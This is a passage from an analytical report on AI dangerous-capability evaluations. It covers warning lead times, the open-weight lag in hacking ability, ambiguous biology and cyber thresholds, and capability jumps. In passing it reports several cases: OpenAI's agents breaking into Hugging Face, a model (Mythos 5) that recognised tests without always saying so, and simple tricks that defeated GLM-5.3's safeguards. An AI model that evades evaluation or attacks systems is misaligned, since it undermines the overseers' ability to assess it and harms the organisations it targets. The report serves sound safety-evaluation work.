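Response times in cybersecurity vary greatly between organisations. A browser maker can find and fix hundreds of flaws in a month, and most of its users get the updates automatically. A hospital may have to test an update against its medical equipment before installing it. One critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change its tactics in a week.

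Biological defences take longer. Leicht and Phillips-Robins mention developing vaccines, building resilient infrastructure and stockpiling protective equipment, all of which take more than a few weeks. COVID-19 vaccine development was exceptionally fast, but almost 11 months still passed between scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020 and Britain authorising the first vaccine to have passed a large clinical trial that December. Vaccinating most of the population took many more months. In 2021 the G7 governments backed a goal of producing a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat, which is still longer than 2.4 months.

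With the same seven-month delay, a developer would need a buffer of almost four doublings to get 11 months of warning at the faster rate, so the alert would have to go off at about one-fourteenth of the dangerous task length instead of a quarter. This calculation is a rough guide, because the doubling times come from hacking and software. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, at different absolute levels, but that doesn't establish a rate for biological weapons work.

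Vaccine developers also can't start work on the basis of a capability warning, because they need a known pathogen. The warning might show that a model can help amateurs make a biological weapon, but not which pathogen they would choose. Officials could respond with measures that work against many pathogens. Leicht and Phillips-Robins recommend putting these in place ahead of time, and suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks and storing protective equipment. They expect governments that rely only on approving models before release to have too little time to build such defences.

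### Lead time before a capability spreads

The formula gives the time before a dangerous capability first exists, usually inside one company. Most people who would misuse it don't have it yet. If the company restricts access and nobody steals the model, the capability spreads when other developers catch up, especially when one releases a similarly capable model for anyone to download. Defenders can also prepare during this delay.

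In June 2026, the intelligence agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that models capable of serious cyber harm were only months from public availability, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are 'months' away*. In Davis's terms, this was strategic warning with a rough date.

Once someone publishes a model's weights, the developer can no longer monitor or ban users or withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI therefore treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. It measures the gap as the number of months between an open-weight model's release and that of the earlier closed model it matches.

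On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, made the same comparison in its own assessment. On AISI's simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI had fewer networks than short tasks and considers the network results weaker evidence. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

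*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a broader measure, Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. For general ability, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) averages the gap since January, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares individual releases. The most recent result, from December, is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro is made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

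| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking, open-weight models of January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
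| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from June to November |

The figures disagree partly because they use different start and end dates. Raschka's 64 days run from the release of Claude Fable 5.1 to the day Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights, and his 93 days run to the day he wrote. Lee and Barry also measured to the date of their analysis. They placed GLM-5.3 between closed models from March and April, six to seven months before October. But Z.ai announced on 14 August that it would hold back the weights for only two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Counting to the end of August gives a gap of roughly four to six months. This figure is more useful to defenders, because their preparation time ends when attackers can download the model.

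The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so general scores may make open-weight models look closer to the best closed ones than they are.

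The gap can also differ between parts of an attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in July tests, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. But in 41 tests of exploit development, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matched June's Claude Mythos 5 on three new and better-defended networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

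AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July, so a reasonable current estimate is that open-weight models are about five months behind in hacking. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, that is roughly one doubling.

### What defenders did with five months

Mythos Preview is an example of how this preparation time can be used. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the organisations with early access used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They wrote for Anthropic, which sells closed models and has an interest in showing that restricted access works. Finding a flaw is only the first step in responding to it, and the total does not show how many flaws had been fixed on users' machines by the time GLM-5.3 arrived about five months later. Anthropic also simulated attacks on GLM-5.3's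 safeguards and found that simple tricks defeated them in 64% to 100% of attempts.

In October, software makers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that some people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, notes that cyber response teams were under strain. He thinks this looks like the system working, since more people and money are going into repairs, but he expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. The five-month head start was evidently too short for defenders to finish the work. But many of the disclosures may have come from defenders who found the flaws first, so they are poor evidence that the head start failed.

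Open-weight models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 while responding to the break-in by OpenAI's agents, and its chief executive argues that systems that stop one attack can help stop many more. A hospital or small software company that had no access to Mythos Preview can now search its own systems for flaws with GLM-5.3. These models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. But attackers pay the same price, and defenders also have to install updates.

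If the developer restricts the model, the two lead times add up. In the example at the faster rate, defenders would have 2.4 months before the capability exists and about five more before it spreads, or about 7.4 months in total. That is ample for a browser maker and may be enough for a company that updates its systems promptly. But even if a biological capability spread no faster than hacking has, defenders would have less than the 11 months that the first COVID-19 vaccine took.

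The extra five months also depend on the developer telling defenders about the capability as soon as it exists. Raschka points out that companies may reach a given score with private models well before they release anything. If a company keeps quiet for three months while rivals are catching up, outsiders lose most of their time to prepare. The gap also gives no protection against a closed model that causes harm itself, as OpenAI's internal model did at Hugging Face.

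## How clearly a test result shows that a threshold has been crossed

In the lead-time formula, the count starts when a test shows that a model has reached the alert level, but many tests don't give a clear answer. Companies write most of their thresholds in words, so testers first have to turn the words into a task, a score and a pass mark. They then have to decide what to do about a model that scores just below the mark, or one that fails a test it might have passed with better tools.

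### From a worded threshold to a score

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes how to design a test for a particular danger. They work at Pattern Labs, a company that designs such tests. The evaluator starts with the decision that the result will inform, then works out which attackers matter and what they might try to do. The evaluator then identifies the abilities that would help those attackers most, and finally sets the level at which each ability becomes dangerous.

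In an example from Gekker and colleagues, an official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that could help people sabotage critical infrastructure. The official is worried about software developers who work at these sites and have no security training. They can already program and know something about the network, so testing the AI system for either skill would be of little use. They would need help moving from one machine to the next while running malicious code. Gekker and colleagues therefore set the threshold at malicious code that moves between machines and causes damage, such as wiping a server, in 10% of attempts.

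The official can now check a fear about sabotage by counting successes, but the count excludes outside attackers, and the risk it indicates depends on how often an insider could try. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would stay below the threshold, yet someone who could make 20 independent attempts without getting caught would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to be reasonably easy to measure and closely tied to the danger. They also want experts who see the results to agree on whether the model has crossed it. Experts should argue about what the threshold means while they design the test, before they see the score.

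It was hard to tell from test results whether a model had crossed Anthropic's main weapons threshold in 2025. The company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the threshold as "the ability to significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One of the tests used as a proxy for this ability was an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who don't.

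The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes how the trial worked for Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of key steps. According to *Claude 4*, a technical summary of the results, the control group scored 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, each plus or minus 13 percentage points. That is an uplift of 2.53 times, below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as the limit for acceptable risk.

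The control group scored 25%, which put the limit at 70%, and the group with Opus 4 fell seven points short. If the control group had scored 22%, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have put the model over the limit. Both differences, seven points and three points, are well within the stated margins.

The numerical threshold is also much narrower than the written one it replaced. The written threshold covered significant help with obtaining, making or using a weapon, whereas the number covers only a 2.8-fold uplift in writing a plan. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) could not tell where the thresholds came from, because Anthropic published neither its reasoning nor the grading list that Deloitte used. They also noticed that Anthropic counted a fivefold uplift as a significant additional risk. From a baseline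 of 25%, that would require a score of 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%. Keeping the grading list secret may deny attackers useful details, but publishing the range of possible scores seems less likely to help them.

### What the biology tests measure

Developers rely heavily on proxy tests, which measure something that should correlate with the dangerous ability but is easier to test. By Ho and Berg's count, automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

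The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio helped to create, is the most demanding of the common question sets. Its questions are about fixing problems with complex laboratory procedures, and they often include images. The question writers tried to choose problems whose answers are not on the internet. Expert virologists who could search the web averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. In 2025 a leading model outscored 94% of the virologists who took the test.

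That result measures knowledge, not the ability to grow a virus or help a beginner grow one. Ho and Berg still consider this test far more informative than the alternatives. In one of those, the model has to spot artificial errors in published laboratory procedures, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. Another consists of multiple-choice questions that often resemble a science quiz.

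Written tests do not measure the manual skill that people gain by doing experiments, and they reveal little about access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive to set up and hard to obtain unnoticed. Some experts think these obstacles matter more than any shortage of knowledge. Ho and Berg are less sure, because virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles, and many people already have access to a laboratory. Like Karnofsky, they find low scores reassuring and high scores hard to interpret.

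A year later, Claude Mythos Preview's results differed widely between two biology tests. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of part of Anthropic's report on the model, gives its score on the virology questions as 57.4%, about 2.6 times the expert average. In a separate trial, people used the model to write out a virology procedure. Their attempts averaged 4.3 critical failures, and none was complete. More than a dozen experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model gave it a median rating of two out of four. They found it saved them meaningful time but did not consistently produce new insights.

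The model scored well above the experts on the questions, but the procedures suggest that it could not yet guide a person through the whole task. The procedure test is closer to the real danger, but its results are less consistent. People who used Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6 critical failures on average, compared with 5.6 for those who used the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may have been worse at this task, or the two groups of people may have differed.

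Laboratory trials come closer still, and the one with 153 participants found no significant benefit from AI. But Ho and Berg warn that such trials can still mislead in either direction. A trial may overstate the risk if it supplies equipment that a real attacker would have to obtain, or understate it if it ends after a few weeks, since a determined group could do more in a year.

### Few thresholds have numbers

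Anthropic's figure of 2.8 came from a system card, the safety report that a company publishes with a new model. The policies that define the thresholds rarely include such figures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the policies of 12 companies in December 2025 for the research organisation SaferAI.

They adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each policy on every one. A company got 0% on a criterion if its policy did not mention it, 10% if the policy only acknowledged it, 25% for a partial treatment and 50% for a moderate one, with further steps up to 100%. Two researchers divided up the first round of scoring, and two more checked the results for consistency. Identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process each count for a quarter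 of the total score.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. On numerical capability thresholds, eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. Their policies tended to use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying an amount.

OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement was an exception. A model would reach it by producing a generational improvement, such as the step from the o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. People could still disagree about what counts as a generation, but they would agree on what to measure.

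Companies gave even fewer numbers for the safeguards that a threshold is meant to trigger. None scored above 10% for these, so none had committed to anything like keeping successful jailbreaks below 1%. No company stated what probability of disaster it would accept, although xAI named more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

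Stelling and colleagues scored the policies against an ideal taken from much older industries, so a median of 18% does not mean that companies do 18% of what safety requires. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored only 54%. They judged what the policies promised rather than what the companies did, so Anthropic got no credit for the trial with its limit of 2.8. They also checked whether a threshold existed, but not whether it was in the right place. SaferAI had helped to write the policy of G42, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that they assessed.

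A numerical threshold in a policy lets outsiders check whether a model has crossed it, even if the number is poorly chosen. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version of August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cybersecurity. Under the final version, nobody outside xAI could use Grok 4's scores to show that it had crossed a threshold.

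### When a company cannot rule it out

Testers need evidence that a model has a dangerous ability before they can conclude that it has crossed the threshold, and evidence that it lacks the ability before they can rule this out. A result such as Opus 4's uplift of 2.53, against a limit of 2.8, may provide neither, so the policy has to specify what happens when the answer is unclear.

According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company's policy at the time required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic therefore didn't have to prove that a model was dangerous before applying them.

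When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, it judged the model far enough below the weapons threshold for its ordinary protections to be enough. But the model had improved on some of the proxy tests, and the company expected a later model to come close to the threshold. It decided to prepare the stronger safeguards for its next most advanced model, whether or not it had established by then that they were necessary.

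Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxy tests, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tried. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail, bioweapons and bad code* reports that testers saw a much greater risk in certain parts of the path to a biological weapon, but that the model also made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. In May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards and said it had not determined whether the model needed them. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said "we can't rule it out" in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

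Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4, under its ordinary protections. Sonnet 4's uplift in the trial was 1.70 times, and Anthropic judged that the model's improvements did not approach the threshold. The company also ruled out the need for the next level of safeguards for Opus 4. It was therefore willing to draw firm conclusions when results were further from a threshold.

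Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified, even though they did not think the tests were strong evidence that AI could help amateurs make biological weapons. These judgements are compatible, because weak evidence of danger may justify a precaution if the evidence of safety is also weak.

Anthropic kept the option of removing the safeguards if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold, but its later models moved further past it. Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. CB-1 resembles the threshold that Anthropic could not rule out for Opus 4.

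| Date | Model | Anthropic's judgement on chemical and biological risk |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out that the model needed stronger safeguards |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kept the same level of safeguards |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kept the same level of safeguards |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Probably past CB-1, below CB-2 |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Treated as past CB-1, below CB-2 but much less clearly than earlier models |
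| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Treated as past CB-1, below CB-2 |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Past CB-1, below CB-2 "with some uncertainty" |

By September 2026 Anthropic judged outright that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities, after some 16 months of doubt about the lower threshold. OpenAI took less than four weeks in the summer of 2026 to go from being unable to rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model to confirming it, perhaps partly because computer security is easier to test.

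Meanwhile, the uncertainty had moved to the next threshold. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, published in August 2025, already listed biology tests meant to rule out the level above the one that Opus 4 had triggered. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi called keeping Opus 4.5 at the existing level "a non-trivial decision". Three months later, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with Anthropic's classification of the new model but thought the process behind it was breaking down.

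*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Opus 4.6, using an experimental set-up, made a program run 427 times faster in a test of AI research skills. The threshold for that task was 100 times. Anthropic left the model's classification unchanged, so passing the threshold did not settle how the model should be classified. That decision may have been right, because a model can do very well on one narrow task without being able to do a researcher's job. If so, the threshold did not measure the ability it was supposed to measure.

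In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which introduced its February 2026 policy, Anthropic admits that capability levels set in advance turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". By then, its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily. The company put less weight on whether a model had crossed a threshold and more on its overall assessment of the risk.

The new approach also changed how Anthropic handles unclear results. In 2025, doubt about Opus 4 was enough to trigger the safeguards for the higher level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 calls its conclusion on CB-2 much less clear than before, but still places the model below the threshold. It adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In response, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners and added biology safeguards to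 Fable 5, the version for general use. A month later, Anthropic classified Opus 5 the same way.

The judgement that Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2 rests mainly on sessions in which people tried to get dangerous help from the model, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence. The testers found the model lacking in strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. The most recent automated test for this threshold that the reviewers knew of was from May.

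### Why a failed test is weak evidence

Barnett and Thiergart argued that tests give only a lower bound on a model's ability. A 2024 experiment shows how far that bound can be below the model's real ability.

Meta's CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, included a group on buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write more data into a section of memory than it can hold. The model received the source code of a small program and had to reply with one input that would exploit the flaw. It could not run the program or write out its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on average. Meta's researchers concluded that current language models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

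Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically difficult, since human experts work by trying something, looking at the result and trying again. They gave the models tools to browse the code, run small scripts and watch the program as it ran. The models could reason at length and take up to 16 steps in each attempt. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.05 to 0.71, and to 1.00 with ten attempts at each problem. These scores include partial credit, so they are not strictly the share of problems solved.

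The table shows their results for three models, including their own rerun of Meta's set-up.

| Model | Set-up | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Meta's | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | With tools | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Meta's | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | With tools | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Meta's | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
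| Gemini 1.5 Flash | With tools | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

On a single attempt in Meta's set-up, all three models looked equally harmless. With tools, the two larger models solved nearly everything within 20 attempts. Repetition alone achieved much less, because all the successes in Meta's set-up were partial. The wording of the task also mattered. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling Gemini 1.5 Flash to find a flaw and exploit it, its score after 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

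Better elicitation can also expose scores that are too high. In a second group of tests, the models had to make a program crash. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 with tools and 20 attempts, but Glazunov and Brand then noticed that some of the programs had a much easier way to crash than the designers had intended. After they removed it, the score fell to 0.55. Although their results were far better than Meta's, they thought models still needed substantial progress before they could make much difference to a security researcher's daily work. Every puzzle in the test contained a flaw, whereas a researcher has to work out where to look.

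Ten attempts help an attacker most when the attacker can tell at once which of them worked, for example by seeing whether a program crashes. Someone with ten different plans for making a pathogen would have to try them out in a laboratory, so repeated attempts probably add less to the danger in biology.

A model that fails a test is probably some way below the threshold if the task was much easier than a real attack and the testers used a version without safety training, with good tools and many attempts. Not every company promises this much effort. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies on their accounts of how they bring out a model's abilities, giving OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, and five companies 0%. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did so at significant rates, and that it did not always say when it recognised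 one.

### Missed warnings and false alarms

If a model's failure on a test proves little about whether it is dangerous, a developer can set the alert level lower, as Barnett and Thiergart advise. The developer will then miss fewer dangerous models but have more false alarms.

The table uses invented figures to show how reducing one type of error increases the other. Of 1,000 hypothetical models, 100 are dangerous. The dangerous models score 70 on average and the harmless ones 50, and scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points.

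| Alert level | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 29% |
| 60 | 84 | 16 | 143 | 63% |
| 50 | 98 | 2 | 450 | 82% |

Lowering the alert level from 70 to 60 catches 34 more dangerous models and flags 123 more harmless ones, or about four false alarms for each extra dangerous model caught. Lowering it further, from 60 to 50, catches only 14 more and adds about 22 false alarms for each. That is still worth doing if missing one dangerous model would do more harm than restricting 22 harmless ones, which might well be true for a model that could help to start a pandemic but probably isn't for one that could help with petty fraud.

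A better test misses fewer dangerous models and flags fewer harmless ones. If the scores varied half as much, an alert level of 60 would catch 98 of the dangerous models and flag only 20 harmless ones. This is the practical reason to spend money on laboratory trials and better elicitation. However, no developer has close to 1,000 models from which to calculate its real error rates.

Military planners have sometimes hoped to wait for a warning that leaves no doubt. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article in the US Army War College's journal, Copple (2024) describes a meeting at which American officers tried to define such a warning for a war plan. They argued for more than 90 minutes and disagreed more at the end than when they began. Gekker and colleagues would have wanted them to agree on a definition before relying on the plan, but Copple doubts that anyone can.

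Before the 1973 war, Israel counted on 48 hours of unambiguous warning, enough time to call up its reserves and move them to the border. Its analysts believed that Egypt would not attack until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter Israel from retaliating deep inside Egypt. They watched Egyptian airfields for preparations. But Egypt had decided to begin with a ground assault across the Suez Canal, which did not depend on destroying the Israeli air force first. It had also held exercises near the canal every year since the late 1960s, so a troop build-up there looked normal. Israel ordered a partial call-up only on the morning of the attack.

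The Israeli checklist tied its threshold to the wrong precursor. Egypt could go to war without meeting it, and the analysts took the missing items as reassurance. A proxy test in biology could fail in the same way. A company that judges a model safe because the model can't design a new pathogen may overlook its ability to help people obtain a known one.

The two American commanders at Pearl Harbor received a general war warning ten days before the attack, and in Copple's view they waited for information that would remove the remaining doubt. About an hour before the first bombs fell, radar operators reported a large group of aircraft. The officer on duty took them for American bombers and told the operators to ignore them.

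Copple concludes that planners should base their plans on ambiguous warning, because they may never get any other kind. The argument is incomplete because it draws on wars that did begin and leaves out ambiguous warnings that were not followed by war, such as the Israeli alarm of May 1973, which damaged David Elazar's credibility. Without counting those, nobody can tell how many false alarms the policy would produce.

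Copple's advice works best when the first response has only small drawbacks and is easy to reverse. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 met both conditions. The company released Opus 4 on schedule with extra safeguards that it could have withdrawn later. It accepted that its filters would sometimes block legitimate questions and would use a moderate amount of extra computing power. The same doubtful evidence would have been a much weaker reason to act if the only available response had been to hold the model back.

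An unclear result is also less persuasive to others than a clear one. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would help create agreement about the risks of AI, but it reports that this happened only to a limited extent. The company could take precautions with its own models while uncertain, but it found that uncertain results made a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

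## Whether capabilities can jump between tests

Even a clear test result describes a model only as it was on the day of the test. Developers who rely on a safety buffer assume that models improve fairly steadily between tests. If one release brings several months' worth of progress, the next model tested may already have passed both the alert level and the dangerous level. In April 2026 Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview a leap in hacking skill, and sceptics replied that the company was exaggerating.

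### What can make a score jump

A sudden rise in scores may mean that progress has sped up, putting the new model further ahead than earlier progress suggested. But testers may also have found a better way to bring out an ability that models already had, as Glazunov and Brand did when they gave GPT-4 Turbo better tools. Or the developer may have kept training the model after the test, so that a later version with the same name scores higher than the one tested.

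| Cause of the jump | What has changed | How to check | What it means for warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real break from trend | The new model is more capable than past progress predicted | Run old and new models on the same hard tests, with the same tools and budget | Part of the safety buffer has gone in one release |
| Better testing | The tools, the budget, the tasks or the grading | Test the older models again with the new method | The ability is older than the alert |
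| A newer version of the same model | The developer has trained the model further | Test the version that people will actually use | The buffer has shrunk between scheduled tests |

An apparent jump caused by better testing is still bad news, because the older model had the dangerous capability all along and people may have been using that model for months.

### The chance of missing a crossing

Testers are more likely to notice that a model has crossed a threshold if their tests are good just above it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place every danger on one scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in their examples.

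| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| y | A level of danger on the scale |
| yₜ | The AI system's true level at time t, which nobody observes directly |
| ŷ | The highest level that the tests detect |
| y* | The danger threshold |
| r(y) | Test sensitivity, the rate at which the tests detect danger at level y |

The tests miss a crossing when the system's true level yₜ is above the threshold y* but the highest level they detect, ŷ, is below it. The chance of this is:

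chance of a miss = exp(−S), where S = ∫ r(y) dy from y* to yₜ

S is the total test sensitivity between the threshold and the system's true level. The exponential comes from multiplying the chances of missing the danger in many small slices. If the sensitivity is 0.5 and we divide one unit of danger into ten equal slices, the tests have about a 5% chance of detecting the danger in each slice, so they miss it in all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. As the slices get thinner, this probability approaches exp(−0.5), or about 61%.

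In one of Bova and colleagues' examples, the threshold is at 5 and the sensitivity of the tests drops to 0.1 above 6, perhaps because nobody had the money to design harder tests. They compare strong and weak tests below 6. They plot the two sensitivities without stating them in the text, but values of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their stated results. If the system reaches level 10, S is 2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.4 with the strong tests and 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9 with the weak ones. The chances of a miss are then 0.09 and 0.41, which match their rounded figures of 0.1 and 0.4.

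| System's true level | Chance of a miss, strong early tests | Chance of a miss, weak early tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 37% | 78% |
| 6 | 14% | 61% |
| 8 | 11% | 50% |
| 10 | 9% | 41% |

Most detection happens between danger levels 5 and 6. Above 6, the system becomes much more dangerous while the chance of detection barely improves. If the weak tests kept their sensitivity of 0.5 all the way to 10, they would miss only 8% of crossings, about as few as the strong tests that stop working at 6. But when danger rises by one unit per time step, they would take 1.5 steps on average to detect a crossing, while those strong tests take just under half a step. Both averages exclude crossings that the tests never detect.

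In this model, a system that jumps from 4 to 10 in a single release has the same 9% or 41% chance of going undetected as one that gets there gradually. But strong tests would probably have detected the gradual one before it reached 6, while the first chance to detect the sudden one comes when it is already at 10.

Where the tests fall on the scale matters as much as how many there are. When Bova and colleagues move the threshold into the thinly tested part of the scale, the chance of a miss rises above 80%. When they concentrate the tests above 6 and leave few between 5 and 6, the average delay grows by about one step. They expect competition to produce such gaps, because a company may pay for good tests early and then cut back as the rewards for releasing quickly grow. Its estimates stay accurate until its models become too capable for the early tests to measure. The error then grows quickly,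 perhaps just after people have concluded that they understand the danger well.

The model assumes that danger is a single quantity and that evaluators know how sensitive their tests are at each level. It also allows no false alarms, so a system never passes a test for a level of danger above its own. The formula treats detections at different levels as independent. Real tests often miss dangers together, because a tester who gives an AI system poor tools will get misleadingly low scores on every test, so the true chance of a miss may be higher than the formula gives. Bova and colleagues say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and they could not work out the sensitivity of any real set of tests. Their percentages illustrate the problem and do not estimate the chance that a particular company will miss something.

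They also consider a government whose newest tests suddenly show much faster growth in dangerous abilities. Either progress has sped up or the earlier tests underestimated it, and they recommend follow-up testing to find out which. Researchers faced this question about Mythos Preview.

### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence in June. It combined about 15 cybersecurity tests into one index and compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month, was about three months ahead, with a 90% interval of one to five months.

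Most of these tests measure exploit development, in which a model works out how to attack through a known flaw. There is good evidence of a real jump in this skill. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic turned the task into a test with 250 attempts per model, and Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6. Almost all its successes used the same two bugs, so they might have come from a narrow trick. When Anthropic removed those bugs and reran the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. It could exploit four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, unreliably. The test left out some of the browser's defences, but did so for every model.

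A real attacker also has to find a flaw, and Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding them. The number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software, and that much extra searching with an older model might also have found many flaws.

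Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, support the sceptics. Its maintainers had reportedly already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in finding flaws were probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. Those advantages would still save defenders a good deal of work.

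### Two versions and worn-out tests

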